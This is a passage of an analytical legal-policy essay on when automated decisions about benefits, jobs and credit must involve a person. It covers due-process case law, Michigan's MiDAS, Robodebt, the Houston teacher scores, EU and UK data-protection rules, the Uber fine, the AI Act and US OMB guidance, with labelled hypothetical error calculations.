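Six years later the Court limited that ruling. The US Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) concerned a man who had received disability benefits since 1968. A state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote that it thought his disability had ended. He could see the evidence and reply in writing, which he did. The agency stopped the benefits anyway, with a right to a full hearing later. The Court held that this was enough, and it set out three factors for deciding what procedure the Constitution requires:

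- **The private interest.** How much the person stands to lose.
- **The risk of error.** How likely the existing procedure is to produce a wrongful loss, and how much an additional or substitute safeguard would probably help.
- **The government's interest.** This includes the money and staff time that the safeguard would take.

The Court thought a disabled worker would usually suffer less than a welfare recipient, since disability benefits don't depend on poverty. It also thought medical reports could be judged on paper, and warned that money spent on hearings for people who probably don't qualify may come "out of the pockets of the deserving". Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that Eldridge's family had lost its home to foreclosure and its furniture to creditors, and that the parents and children had slept in one bed.

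Under the *Mathews* test, even an accurate system may need safeguards. The test weighs what a safeguard adds against the burden it imposes, so one that imposes little burden may be worth having even when errors are rare. *Mathews* can still be used to argue that a more accurate system needs fewer safeguards, because the Court judged the risk of error across "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", which favours a system with good average accuracy. But a good average can hide errors that all fall on one kind of person, such as people who change jobs often.

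### What does a reviewer add?

In this hypothetical example, the benefits agency's system proposes 10,000 withholdings in one year, of which 400 are wrong. Officials review every file but stop only 30% of the wrong proposals (120), a smaller share than the official in the earlier example stopped. They also mistakenly stop 2% of the 9,600 correct ones (192).

In a third arrangement, the agency could send all 10,000 people the records behind the calculation and have officials read only the files of those who object. Suppose 250 of the 400 wrongly accused people object, and officials accept 200 of their objections. Another 500 people who do owe money also object, and officials wrongly clear 50 of them.

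| | No safeguard | Officials review every file | Claimants get the records and can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful withholdings | 400 | 280 | 200 |
| Correct withholdings blocked | 0 | 192 | 50 |
| Total errors | 400 | 472 | 250 |
| Files that officials read | 0 | 10,000 | 750 |

Reviewing every file raises total errors from 400 to 472 but cuts the number of people who wrongly lose money from 400 to 280. Officials prevent 120 wrongful withholdings but also block 192 correct ones. By the same weighing as in the earlier example, review therefore does less harm if taking money wrongly is more than 1.6 times as bad as leaving a debt uncollected.

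Staff time raises the threshold. Suppose each review costs €15 and each blocked withholding costs the agency the full €2,400. The agency then spends €150,000 on reviews and loses €460,800 in debts, which comes to about €5,090 for every wrongful withholding it prevents. Each claimant spared keeps €2,400 that she never owed, so the reviews are worth their cost if sparing her the hardship is worth roughly another €2,690. That seems reasonable for a family that would have missed its rent, but much less so for someone with savings.

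On these figures, letting claimants object prevents more wrongful withholdings than either alternative, but only because so many of them reply. If officials accept four out of five well-founded objections, more than 150 of the 400 people must object for this arrangement to prevent more than a full review would. If the letters are vague or go to old addresses, few people will object, and reviewing every file will protect claimants better.

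### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan has figures for decisions with and without a person. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) began handling unemployment benefits in October 2013. A federal district court's opinion in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020) describes how MiDAS could flag a claim, send a questionnaire, use a logic tree to find fraud, issue the notice and start collecting, although staff could take over parts of the process. Failing to return the questionnaire led to a finding of fraud, as did some of the multiple-choice answers. The state's unemployment agency stopped making fraud findings automatically in August 2015.

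A first state review found that 93% of the findings it checked were wrong (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). The fullest count, in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), covers 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the other 22,589, where the computer had referred the case to an investigator.

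The investigators may have prevented many false accusations, but we can't tell how many from these figures. Nobody assigned the cases at random, and those that went to an investigator may have been stronger from the start. Even if the investigators caused the whole difference, the agency later withdrew nearly half of the accusations they had handled.

Partial results from the same review suggest what went wrong in the cases that involved staff. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged wages from employers' quarterly reports, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). A worker who earned all her wages for the quarter in January and lost her job in February would appear to have been earning in March while she claimed benefits. An investigator using the averaged figure would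 see a discrepancy that the averaging had created.

Most of the people whose fraud findings the state reversed had received money they weren't entitled to, but they had not meant to cheat. Much of the error therefore concerned intent, which the system had inferred from a ticked box or from silence. The state noted that appeals often bring out facts the agency didn't have. Its administrative law judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions in the year to September 2016, almost all of which fell after automatic fraud findings had ended.

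Many people never got that far. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered claims that most of those accused learned of the finding only after the time to appeal had run out, and that the agency didn't answer its phones. Carr (2024) recounts in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that lawyers found neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for the accusations. One reason may have been that the system often lacked the information it needed because of a fault in importing data, as Government Technology reported in *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. People lost wages, tax refunds and homes, and some went bankrupt.

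The court held in 2019 that the claimants had shown a plausible violation of due process. Its analysis was the same as if an official, rather than a computer, had triggered the loss of benefits. Under this reasoning, automated decisions are not exempt from due process, but automation alone doesn't violate it.

By the time the Sixth Circuit decided *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), only four claimants remained, and the evidence showed that none of them had lost benefits they were still receiving. Each had received notices, with 30 days to object, months or years before the state collected anything. On those facts, no earlier case clearly forbade what two supervisors had done, so they won immunity. The court did not decide whether the notices were adequate. A separate case in the state courts settled in January 2024 for $20 million, covering about 3,000 people.

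The Associated Press (2017) reported that Michigan's legislature responded by forbidding fraud findings without human verification. Human approval would have changed little if the reviewer had only an averaged wage and an unanswered questionnaire. A reviewer who had the weekly wages and had spoken to the claimant could have judged whether she meant to deceive anyone. Michigan needed people to gather this evidence, and it needed notices that reached the accused.

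### Robodebt and the wrong rule

Robodebt made the same mistake across Australia. Its data matching spread each person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights, although benefits depended on what the person earned in each fortnight. A student who worked full time in the summer and claimed support during term could therefore report everything correctly and still appear to owe money. The student then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

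When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people. The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not appear to comply with the law. Among other things, it recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, offer a clear route to review, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms behind them.

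More accurate software would not have helped, because the calculations correctly followed a rule that was wrong. An official who checked those calculations would have approved them. Previously, when tax and benefit records disagreed, officers often obtained payslips from the employer before raising a debt. The government could have prevented most of the harm by keeping that practice, or by refusing to claim a debt without evidence of fortnightly income, whether or not an official signed each notice.

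### Houston's secret scores

The Houston teachers' case involved people at every stage. Starting in 2010, the Houston Independent School District rated teachers partly by how much their students' test scores grew compared with the state average. The private company SAS converted this growth into ratings on a five-step scale, from well above to well below average. In 2011 the district declined to renew more than 200 contracts, citing low scores.

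SAS kept its method as a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could recalculate a score. Mistakes could come from the data or from the code. Correcting one quickly was impractical, because a new analysis could change other teachers' scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' procedural due process claim go forward on the ground that they had no way to check whether their scores were right. The judge did not order SAS to reveal its method. If a policy of taking people's jobs depends on a secret, the remedy is to drop the policy and leave the secret alone. (Defendants have raised a similar complaint about secret risk scores at sentencing, as in *State v. Loomis*.)

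The teachers lost their other constitutional claims. The judge accepted that the scores were rationally connected to the goal of having good teachers, since the Constitution lets governments use imprecise tools. The case then settled without a final ruling. Another human approver would not have solved the teachers' problem. A head teacher could refuse to act on a score that didn't match what she saw in the classroom, but neither she nor the teacher could test the score itself. The teachers needed the evidence against them in a form they could check.

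### Citron and Coglianese

Danielle Citron's 2008 article *Technological Due Process* described much of this problem. American agencies traditionally make general rules after public comment, and apply them to individuals after notice and a hearing. Citron argued that automated systems make and apply rules at the same time, without either set of safeguards. Programmers change a rule when they turn it into code, and the public never gets to comment on the code. In Colorado, programmers had put hundreds of incorrect rules into the state's benefits system.

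She did not expect a final human review to fix this, because hearing officers tend to assume that the computer is right. She wanted systems to keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, and agencies to test their systems before and after launch. An officer who relied on a computer's output would have to explain why. These proposals would give a human reviewer evidence to examine, which the reviewers in Michigan and Houston largely lacked.

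Citron also thought the *Mathews* test fits automated systems badly, because finding out how a program works is a large one-time expense that brings benefits over many cases. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an expert would charge €200,000 to analyze the agency's program. No court would order that to protect one claimant's €2,400. Spread over 400 wrongful withholdings, the fee comes to €500 each. Courts that apply the test to one claimant at a time can therefore reject a safeguard that would easily pay for itself.

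Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, is more confident in the existing law. He argues that an agency can give adequate reasons by describing in general terms how its algorithm works, what it is meant to achieve and how its results compare with those of the old process. He suggests testing a system on randomly chosen cases that officials decide in parallel, and having panels of experts examine the disagreements. Courts already accept this kind of proof for instruments. When an agency fines a food company for storing food too warm, it has to show that the thermometer is accurate but doesn't have to explain how the thermometer works.

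The comparison is a good one, but a company that doubts the reading can check it by putting its own thermometer in the cold store. The Houston teachers had no equivalent check. A validation study can show that a system is usually right, but a claimant also needs to find out whether it is right about her. An agency could meet both needs by publishing the study and giving each person the data and rules behind her own result.

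Coglianese thinks automation would pass the balancing test quite easily, because it should reduce errors and costs. That is plausible for a system that does both, but MiDAS did not. Human hearings set a low standard. He cites a study of one Social Security office in which some judges granted fewer than 10% of claims and others more than 90%. But the test also depends on the value of an added safeguard, and automation makes some safeguards cheaper. A program that calculates a debt can include the calculation in the letter at almost no cost.

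He fears losing empathy, which the balancing test hardly recognises. He proposes replacing the right to a human decision with a right to human empathy, so that agencies would use the staff time saved by automation to listen to people. This would suit a claimant who needs help to understand a letter, but it would frustrate one who explains that the deduction will leave her unable to pay for medicine if the sympathetic official has no power to stop it.

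Just Security's *Process Rights and the Automation of Public Services through AI* goes further and treats some of the procedural rights themselves as negotiable. People are inconsistent across similar cases, and machines miss differences between cases. The essay argues that once a system is good enough, letting officials intervene may make public services worse, and the right to individual consideration may have to shrink. The law would then focus on how agencies buy and validate their systems. Better procurement might well have stopped MiDAS, but it would not reveal that an employer had typed the wrong number into an otherwise excellent system. The claimant is the person most likely to know about that error.

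### Does a human make the decision feel fairer?

Due process has a purpose besides accuracy. In a 1951 opinion that the Court quoted in *Mathews*, Justice Frankfurter defended notice and a hearing as a way both to find the truth and to leave people feeling that justice has been done. If people feel this only when a human decides, that is a reason to involve a human even where the machine makes fewer mistakes.

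Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, tested this with 1,598 online participants in the United States. Each read three short descriptions of government decisions, about police searches, school admissions and where to settle refugees. The researchers varied who decided. In one version a human decided alone, and in another an algorithm decided and no one could override it. In the two mixed versions a human had the final say. In one of these, the human always analysed the case independently, and in the other, the human usually relied on the algorithm and only sometimes did an independent analysis. Participants rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7 without learning the outcome.

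The algorithm paired with a human who always did an independent analysis scored highest, at 5.20. A human alone scored 4.89, a human who usually followed the algorithm scored 4.84, and the algorithm alone scored 4.64. The difference between the two middle scores was not statistically significant. Every score was above the midpoint of the scale, so participants found even the fully automated procedure fairly acceptable.

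Participants preferred close human involvement partly because they believed it produces more accurate decisions. When the researchers controlled for participants' estimates of accuracy, the preference for this arrangement over a human deciding alone became much smaller, but the dislike of fully automated decisions barely changed. People therefore seem to object to full automation for reasons other than expected mistakes, although the effect is small and participants were judging a story in which they had nothing to lose.

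Earlier experiments that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach review had mixed results. In several, people rated human judges as fairer than algorithmic ones, in matters from consumer refunds to sentencing. But students in one study thought an algorithm was fairer than a committee for university admissions, and public employees in another preferred algorithms for simple tasks and humans for complex ones. In a traffic enforcement experiment, Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer when a picture suggested that the local force had few Black members, so whether people see a human as fairer evidently depends on who they expect that human to be.

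These results are weak support for a rule that a person must approve every decision. Participants rated a human who usually followed the algorithm about as highly as one who did all the work, even though the description stated how rarely that person would look at a case independently. An agency might therefore be tempted to have officials examine only a few files, since it could still get most of the public approval that comes from human involvement. A claimant whose file nobody opened would still need a letter she could understand and a way to submit her payslips.

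## Which decisions do EU and UK law route through a person?

The EU started with a general rule, whereas Michigan's legislature required human verification for one kind of finding after the state's unemployment agency had wrongly accused tens of thousands of people. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR has applied to companies and most public bodies since May 2018. A separate directive with a similar rule covers the police and criminal justice.

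The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), which the EU's national privacy regulators wrote together, treat Article 22 as a ban that applies whether or not anyone objects, rather than a right that a person has to invoke. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), has since agreed, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision making*.

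Because Article 22 is a ban, the agency breaks the law the first time its software withholds €200 from the claimant's monthly benefits, unless an exception applies. If Article 22 were only a right to object, the agency could let the software withhold the money every month until she complained.

### What the ban covers

The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and it doesn't matter what technology produces one. The Working Party's examples of automated decisions include a speeding fine based purely on evidence from a camera. The same rules apply to an AI agent that plans its own steps and a thirty-year-old payroll program if each ends up changing what somebody receives. In the overpayment case, the withholding is clearly a decision. The calculation before it looks like preparation, although the CJEU has made it harder to distinguish preparation from a decision.

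A decision is solely automated if no person takes part in it, and an organisation can't escape the ban by inventing a role for someone. If an official routinely applies the system's results without any real influence on them, the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party still counts the decision as solely automated. The person checking a decision needs the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data. Many Robodebt staff processed debt notices without properly checking them, so their involvement would probably have failed this test even though every notice formally involved a person.

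The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect. Cancelling a contract, refusing a social benefit and refusing someone entry to a country all have legal effects. Decisions about credit, health care, jobs and university places can have similarly significant effects. Most targeted advertising doesn't, though it might for a person in financial trouble who keeps seeing advertisements for high-interest loans.

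### Three exceptions, and a wide one for the state

An organisation may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it.

The Working Party reads "necessary" strictly. If an effective and less intrusive method exists, the organisation has to use it. An employer who receives tens of thousands of applications for one post may let software produce the shortlist, because nobody could read them all. A benefits agency can seldom rely on consent, because a claimant who needs the money is hardly free to refuse.

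The remaining ground, authorisation by law, matters most for coercive decisions. A parliament can let the agency withhold benefits without an official's involvement, provided the same law lays down suitable safeguards for the claimant. Article 22 specifies minimum safeguards only for decisions based on contract or consent: the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, it leaves the choice of safeguards to the legislature, though the GDPR's preamble, which isn't binding by itself, recommends human intervention there too. A bank's customer therefore has a more definite right to human intervention than a person whose benefit the state is cutting. Engin and colleagues would want the reverse, since they reserve their non-delegable core for the state's power over individuals.

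Two German statutes use this freedom differently. Under the general statute on administrative procedure, a machine may issue a decision alone only where another law permits it and the decision involves no discretion or room for assessment. This comes close to requiring a person whenever the rules don't settle the outcome. The social benefits code is looser and allows full automation unless something in the case calls for an official. The agency must still consider relevant facts that the claimant supplies and the automated process would have missed, so this code relies more on claimants to raise those facts.

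Where the ban applies, a person has to take part before the decision is made, which in practice means an approval gate or a human decision-maker. Under an exception, the person affected can ask for human intervention after the system has decided, by which time any money involved may be gone. The Working Party expects the reviewer to reassess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person has added.

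### When a score is already a decision

SCHUFA, a private German company, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely someone is to repay a loan. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes she will behave as the group has. After a lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ, she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It said that its customers made the actual decisions.

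The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) describes a gap that the German court hearing the case saw in the law. If the lender alone had made a decision, SCHUFA did not have to explain it to OQ, and the lender couldn't explain a score that it hadn't calculated.

The CJEU held that SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the finding that persuaded the Court: a bank refused the loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. If the score counted only as preparation, companies could avoid Article 22 by having one company produce the score and another act on it.

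By the same reasoning, an agency might not solve its problem by adding an official at the end of the process. Suppose a contractor scores every claimant for the risk of overpayment, and officials stop payments in nearly all the high-scoring cases. The contractor's score might then count as the decision, in which case the contractor would need its own exception. The judgment concerned contracts, so applying it to benefits would extend it, but the gap in protection would be the same.

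The Court didn't define "strongly", and the rate at which reviewers agree with a system can't settle the question. Suppose 10 of a system's 1,000 proposals are wrong. A perfect reviewer would approve 990 of them, and a reviewer who never opened a file would approve all 1,000. To distinguish the two, a regulator would have to look at what reviewers read and what happens when the system is wrong. A rule based on agreement alone would also penalise accurate systems, because careful reviewers would agree with them more often.

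The judgment left the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised SCHUFA's scores, and did not itself ban credit scoring. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), an article in the trade publication PPC Land, reports that a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain how it calculated individual scores.

### How much must the organisation explain?

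A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, although *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the GDPR entitles people to request about automated decisions. A second court, which had to enforce that ruling, asked the CJEU what the company had to hand over.

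In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that the company had to explain to the customer the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to obtain, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. A formula isn't enough, because most people couldn't use it. Telling the customer how much a change in her data would have changed the result might be enough.

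Like a good notice, such an explanation would tell the benefits claimant which employer, months and earnings the €2,400 is based on. A general description of how the agency matches records would probably not satisfy the Court. The word "actually" also rules out reasons that a language model makes up after the decision.

A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). The Houston teachers got no such inquiry into their secret scores. In the EU, a person can find out more without the organisation having to abandon the system, though she may see only what the regulator or court allows.

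### Uber's deactivated drivers

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained to France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, so the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), led the investigation. On 21 August 2026 the AP announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber for conduct between 2018 and 2022.

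Uber's software tracked drivers' behavior and customer ratings. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports findings that suspected fraud led to temporary deactivation, while low ratings led to temporary and sometimes permanent deactivation. The grounds for suspecting fraud included taking unnecessary detours that raised the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The AP found that no human had assessed these cases first, and that drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were blocked.

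The fine also covers a breach of Article 13, which requires organisations to tell people about automated decisions when collecting their data. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber had not informed drivers sufficiently, and it has since stopped both violations.

Uber rejects the decision and calls the fine disproportionate. In a statement quoted in *Dutch regulator fines Uber €824.99m over automated driver dismissals* (Vimal, 2026), the company said that the AP had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" and that Uber's safeguards include human review and a chance to appeal. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and never became permanent without human review. It also denied ever automating permanent deactivations for low ratings, and said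 that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts for that reason in 2021.

If Uber is right about permanent deactivation, the AP's most serious finding fails, but its finding about suspensions stands. The suspensions were short, which is relevant to whether they had a similarly significant effect. The AP evidently thinks that suddenly losing all income from the platform is enough. That is hard to dispute for a driver with a car loan, though a twenty-minute block would be different. The figure of 126 covers only one year and one ground, so it excludes drivers whom the software suspended for suspected fraud. PPC Land notes that the AP has published no total.

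The GDPR caps such fines at 4% of worldwide turnover. Uber's turnover was about €44.5 billion in 2025, which puts the cap at about €1.78 billion, and the AP imposed a little under half of that. Only Meta has received a larger GDPR fine, €1.2 billion in 2023. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. Its disputes over two earlier Dutch fines, of €10 million and €290 million, are also unresolved. By one count from May 2026, courts had annulled, or companies were still contesting, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then.

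Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, said that the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". She was describing an approval gate, which means a driver who really is cheating passengers can continue until someone reviews the case. Uber could have reduced that harm by withholding the disputed fares and leaving the account open until the review.

Because the AP found no human involvement, its decision doesn't show how much would have been enough. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal addressed that question more directly in 2023, in cases that drivers brought against Uber and its rival Ola. It found that several of the companies' processes were automated decisions, including ride allocation, pricing, fraud scores and some deactivations. It considered Uber staff's role in deactivations little more than symbolic. In draft guidance from March 2025, the AP asks for assessors who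 have real authority to overrule an algorithm and use that authority when they should.

Another case may show where an approval gate becomes impractical. In Rechtspraak.nl's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation argues that Uber also breaks Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay for each trip and chooses which driver gets the trip. People could not approve every such choice quickly enough for waiting passengers. If the foundation wins, Uber would have to rely on an exception, probably necessity for the contract, or change what the software decides.

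### The AI Act and the power to intervene

The GDPR regulates decisions about people, however they are made, while the EU's 2024 AI Act regulates AI systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, monitoring workers, deciding whether to dismiss them, and helping public authorities grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. The Act also treats AI as high-risk when it has a safety function in certain products, such as medical devices and lifts.

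Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
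- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

Another article requires the organisation that uses the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. (How to staff and test such oversight is a large subject of its own.)

Having the power to override a decision is different from having to approve it. Suppose the benefits agency's system makes 200 deductions an hour while an official watches a screen, understands the error reports and can reverse any deduction or stop the run. The agency might well comply with Article 14, although nobody has looked at most of the cases. It would still break Article 22 of the GDPR unless a law authorised the automated deductions. An official might also read every file with care, so that no decision was solely automated, but use a system so opaque that it failed Article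 14. The agency has to comply with both articles.

The AI Act contains one true approval gate, which covers remote biometric identification, where a system identifies people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. The user may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The second check helps only if the two people judge independently. Suppose each of them wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm one false match in a hundred, but if the second person trusts the first, the rate stays at one in ten.

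EU or national law may drop the two-person rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the most coercive uses. One person may then be enough. Even so, other parts of the Act forbid police to take a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the basis of the software's match.

None of these Article 14 duties applies yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in products to 2 August 2028. Until then, Article 22 of the GDPR is the main rule on human involvement in individual decisions.

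The GDPR will still be needed for some automated decisions once the AI Act's rules apply, because the Act excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. Robodebt's income averaging was such a rule, so the GDPR, rather than the AI Act, would probably cover a European copy of the scheme.

### Britain's permission with safeguards

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but on 5 February 2026 Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*. Solely automated significant decisions, which Article 22 banned with exceptions, are now generally allowed with safeguards, though restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnicity or religion.

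| | EU, Article 22 | UK, Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Solely automated significant decisions are unlawful | They are lawful, with safeguards |
| What changes that | A contract that makes them necessary, explicit consent or an authorising law | Sensitive data, which brings back a ban with exceptions |
| Safeguards for the person | Human intervention, a chance to respond and a right to contest, where the basis is contract or consent; otherwise the authorising law sets them | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a right to contest |

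The UK exceptions for decisions based on sensitive data are narrow. One applies if the person the decision is about has explicitly consented to the use of all the data involved. The other applies if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is also necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. An agency that decides about disability benefits would usually hold medical records, so it would have to meet one of these conditions, but an agency that only compares wages with payments might not have to.

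UK law also forbids organisations from making significant decisions solely by automated means when they rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal ground that lets them use a person's data without the usual step of weighing that person's interests.

For most other decisions, UK law no longer requires an organisation to involve a person before it acts, but the organisation must let those affected reach a person afterwards. A public agency still needs a legal power to withhold a claimant's money. The UK safeguards also apply to decisions that a statute authorises, so in that respect they protect claimants better than EU law does. But they don't require the organisation to delay the decision, so a claimant can lose two months' money while she waits for a person to read her objection.

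The new approach also depends on people using their rights. In a survey that the AP published in April 2026, nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know that they could ask for human intervention when an automated system makes a decision about them. In the earlier hypothetical case with 400 wrongful withholdings, letting claimants object worked better than reviewing every file only if more than 150 of them objected. If two in five claimants (160) didn't know they could object, more than 150 of the other 240 would have to do so. UK law requires the organisation to inform people about the decision, and a clear letter could make them much more likely to object.

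### What counts as meaningful involvement in the UK?

None of these safeguards apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, so organisations have a reason to claim that someone was. Article 22A defines a "solely automated" decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. The only factor it names for judging whether involvement was meaningful is how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict things about someone.

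The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) gives more detail on the test in its guidance on AI and data protection. Reviewers must actively check the system's recommendation, not apply it routinely. They need real influence on the outcome, including the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. They should weigh and interpret it, and consider all the available data and other relevant factors. EU regulators have used a very similar test since 2017, so an official who signs without reading would fail the test in both the UK and the EU.

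The ICO issued draft guidance on the new articles in March 2026, but ministers could override the regulator's view. Article 22D lets the Secretary of State, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that define particular arrangements as meaningful human involvement or as lacking it. These regulations could settle hard cases, such as whether an official can review fifty similar deductions as a batch. They could also declare a weak form of review sufficient, and the people affected would then lose both careful review and their statutory safeguards.

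### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The EU may soften its own rule. The Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would amend the GDPR and other laws. Article 22 currently gives people a right not to be subject to certain solely automated decisions. The proposal would replace that right with a list of conditions under which organisations may make such decisions. The conditions would still be a contract, a law that authorises the decision, or explicit consent.

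The proposal's main change is that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. An employer could use software to sift job applications even if its recruiters had time to read them all, whereas the Working Party's reading requires the employer to show that people couldn't realistically have sifted them. The decision would still have to be necessary for the contract, and applicants would keep their right to human intervention afterwards.

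PPC Land argues that the Uber case would have looked different under this text. It might have, because Uber could have defended deactivations as necessary for its contracts with drivers without explaining why no employee could check them. Uber would still have had to show that the contracts required deactivation on such grounds, and to offer drivers human intervention and a way to contest the result. The finding that Uber told drivers too little is based on a different article.

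The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, set out its position on 21 October 2026 in document ST 14756/2026. The current Article 22 remains in force until the Council and the European Parliament agree on a text. The Commission's proposed change to the contract condition would make little difference to the benefits agency, because it has no contract with its claimants. Whether an official must approve the €200 deduction would still depend mostly on what the national parliament has authorised.

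## Which decisions do US and Canadian rules route through a person?

The United States has no equivalent of the GDPR's Article 22, and no federal statute gives people a general right to a human decision. Constitutional due process guarantees a fair procedure but doesn't specify who or what must decide. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* proposed that people should be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a human "where appropriate", but it was not binding. The binding US rules each cover a single field, and most involve a person only after the decision. Canada's federal government has a single graded scheme for its own decisions.

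### High-impact AI in federal agencies

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. Its main safeguards apply only to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including deciding whether someone remains eligible for a benefit, detecting benefit fraud and screening job applicants. An official who thinks a listed use falls outside the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

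OMB requires seven minimum practices for high-impact uses: testing before launch, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, trained operators, human oversight, a route of appeal, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. None of these is an approval gate. The human oversight must be "suitable", with a fail-safe where practicable. OMB does not require approval every time because some safety mechanisms must act at once to prevent harm. That is a good reason to let a fire-suppression system act without approval, but it usually doesn't apply to a deduction from someone's benefits, which can wait a week.

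People affected by a decision must get a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", and an agency may use its existing appeal process. If no official reviews a claimant's case before her payments are cut, she has to object afterward.

OMB requires one signature, from the official who accepts the risk of the whole system. Before that official signs, someone in the agency who took no part in developing the system must review the impact assessment. OMB therefore requires a named person to approve the system's adoption, but not each deduction.

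Much depends on how an agency reads the words "a principal basis". If an agent proposes a deduction and an official signs it, the agency may argue that the official's judgement was the real basis. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has made a similar argument. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) reports that the department classified several presumed high-impact tools as not high-impact because staff did not fully rely on the output. In January 2026, the trade publication FedScoop had noted the department's heavy use of this exemption.

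The memorandum gives that argument little support. OMB states that a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", and the phrase "*a* principal basis" allows for more than one. But OMB accepts that AI can contribute to a listed activity without being a principal basis. An official who obtains the payslips and works out the debt before she sees the system's figure might fit that description, but one who sees €2,400 on a screen and signs does not. Froude goes further, arguing that nobody can review an output without being influenced by it. That may be true, but influence is a much lower threshold than a principal basis, and almost any tool that informs an official would meet it.

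The government's personnel office has also read the definition narrowly. In August 2026 it advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

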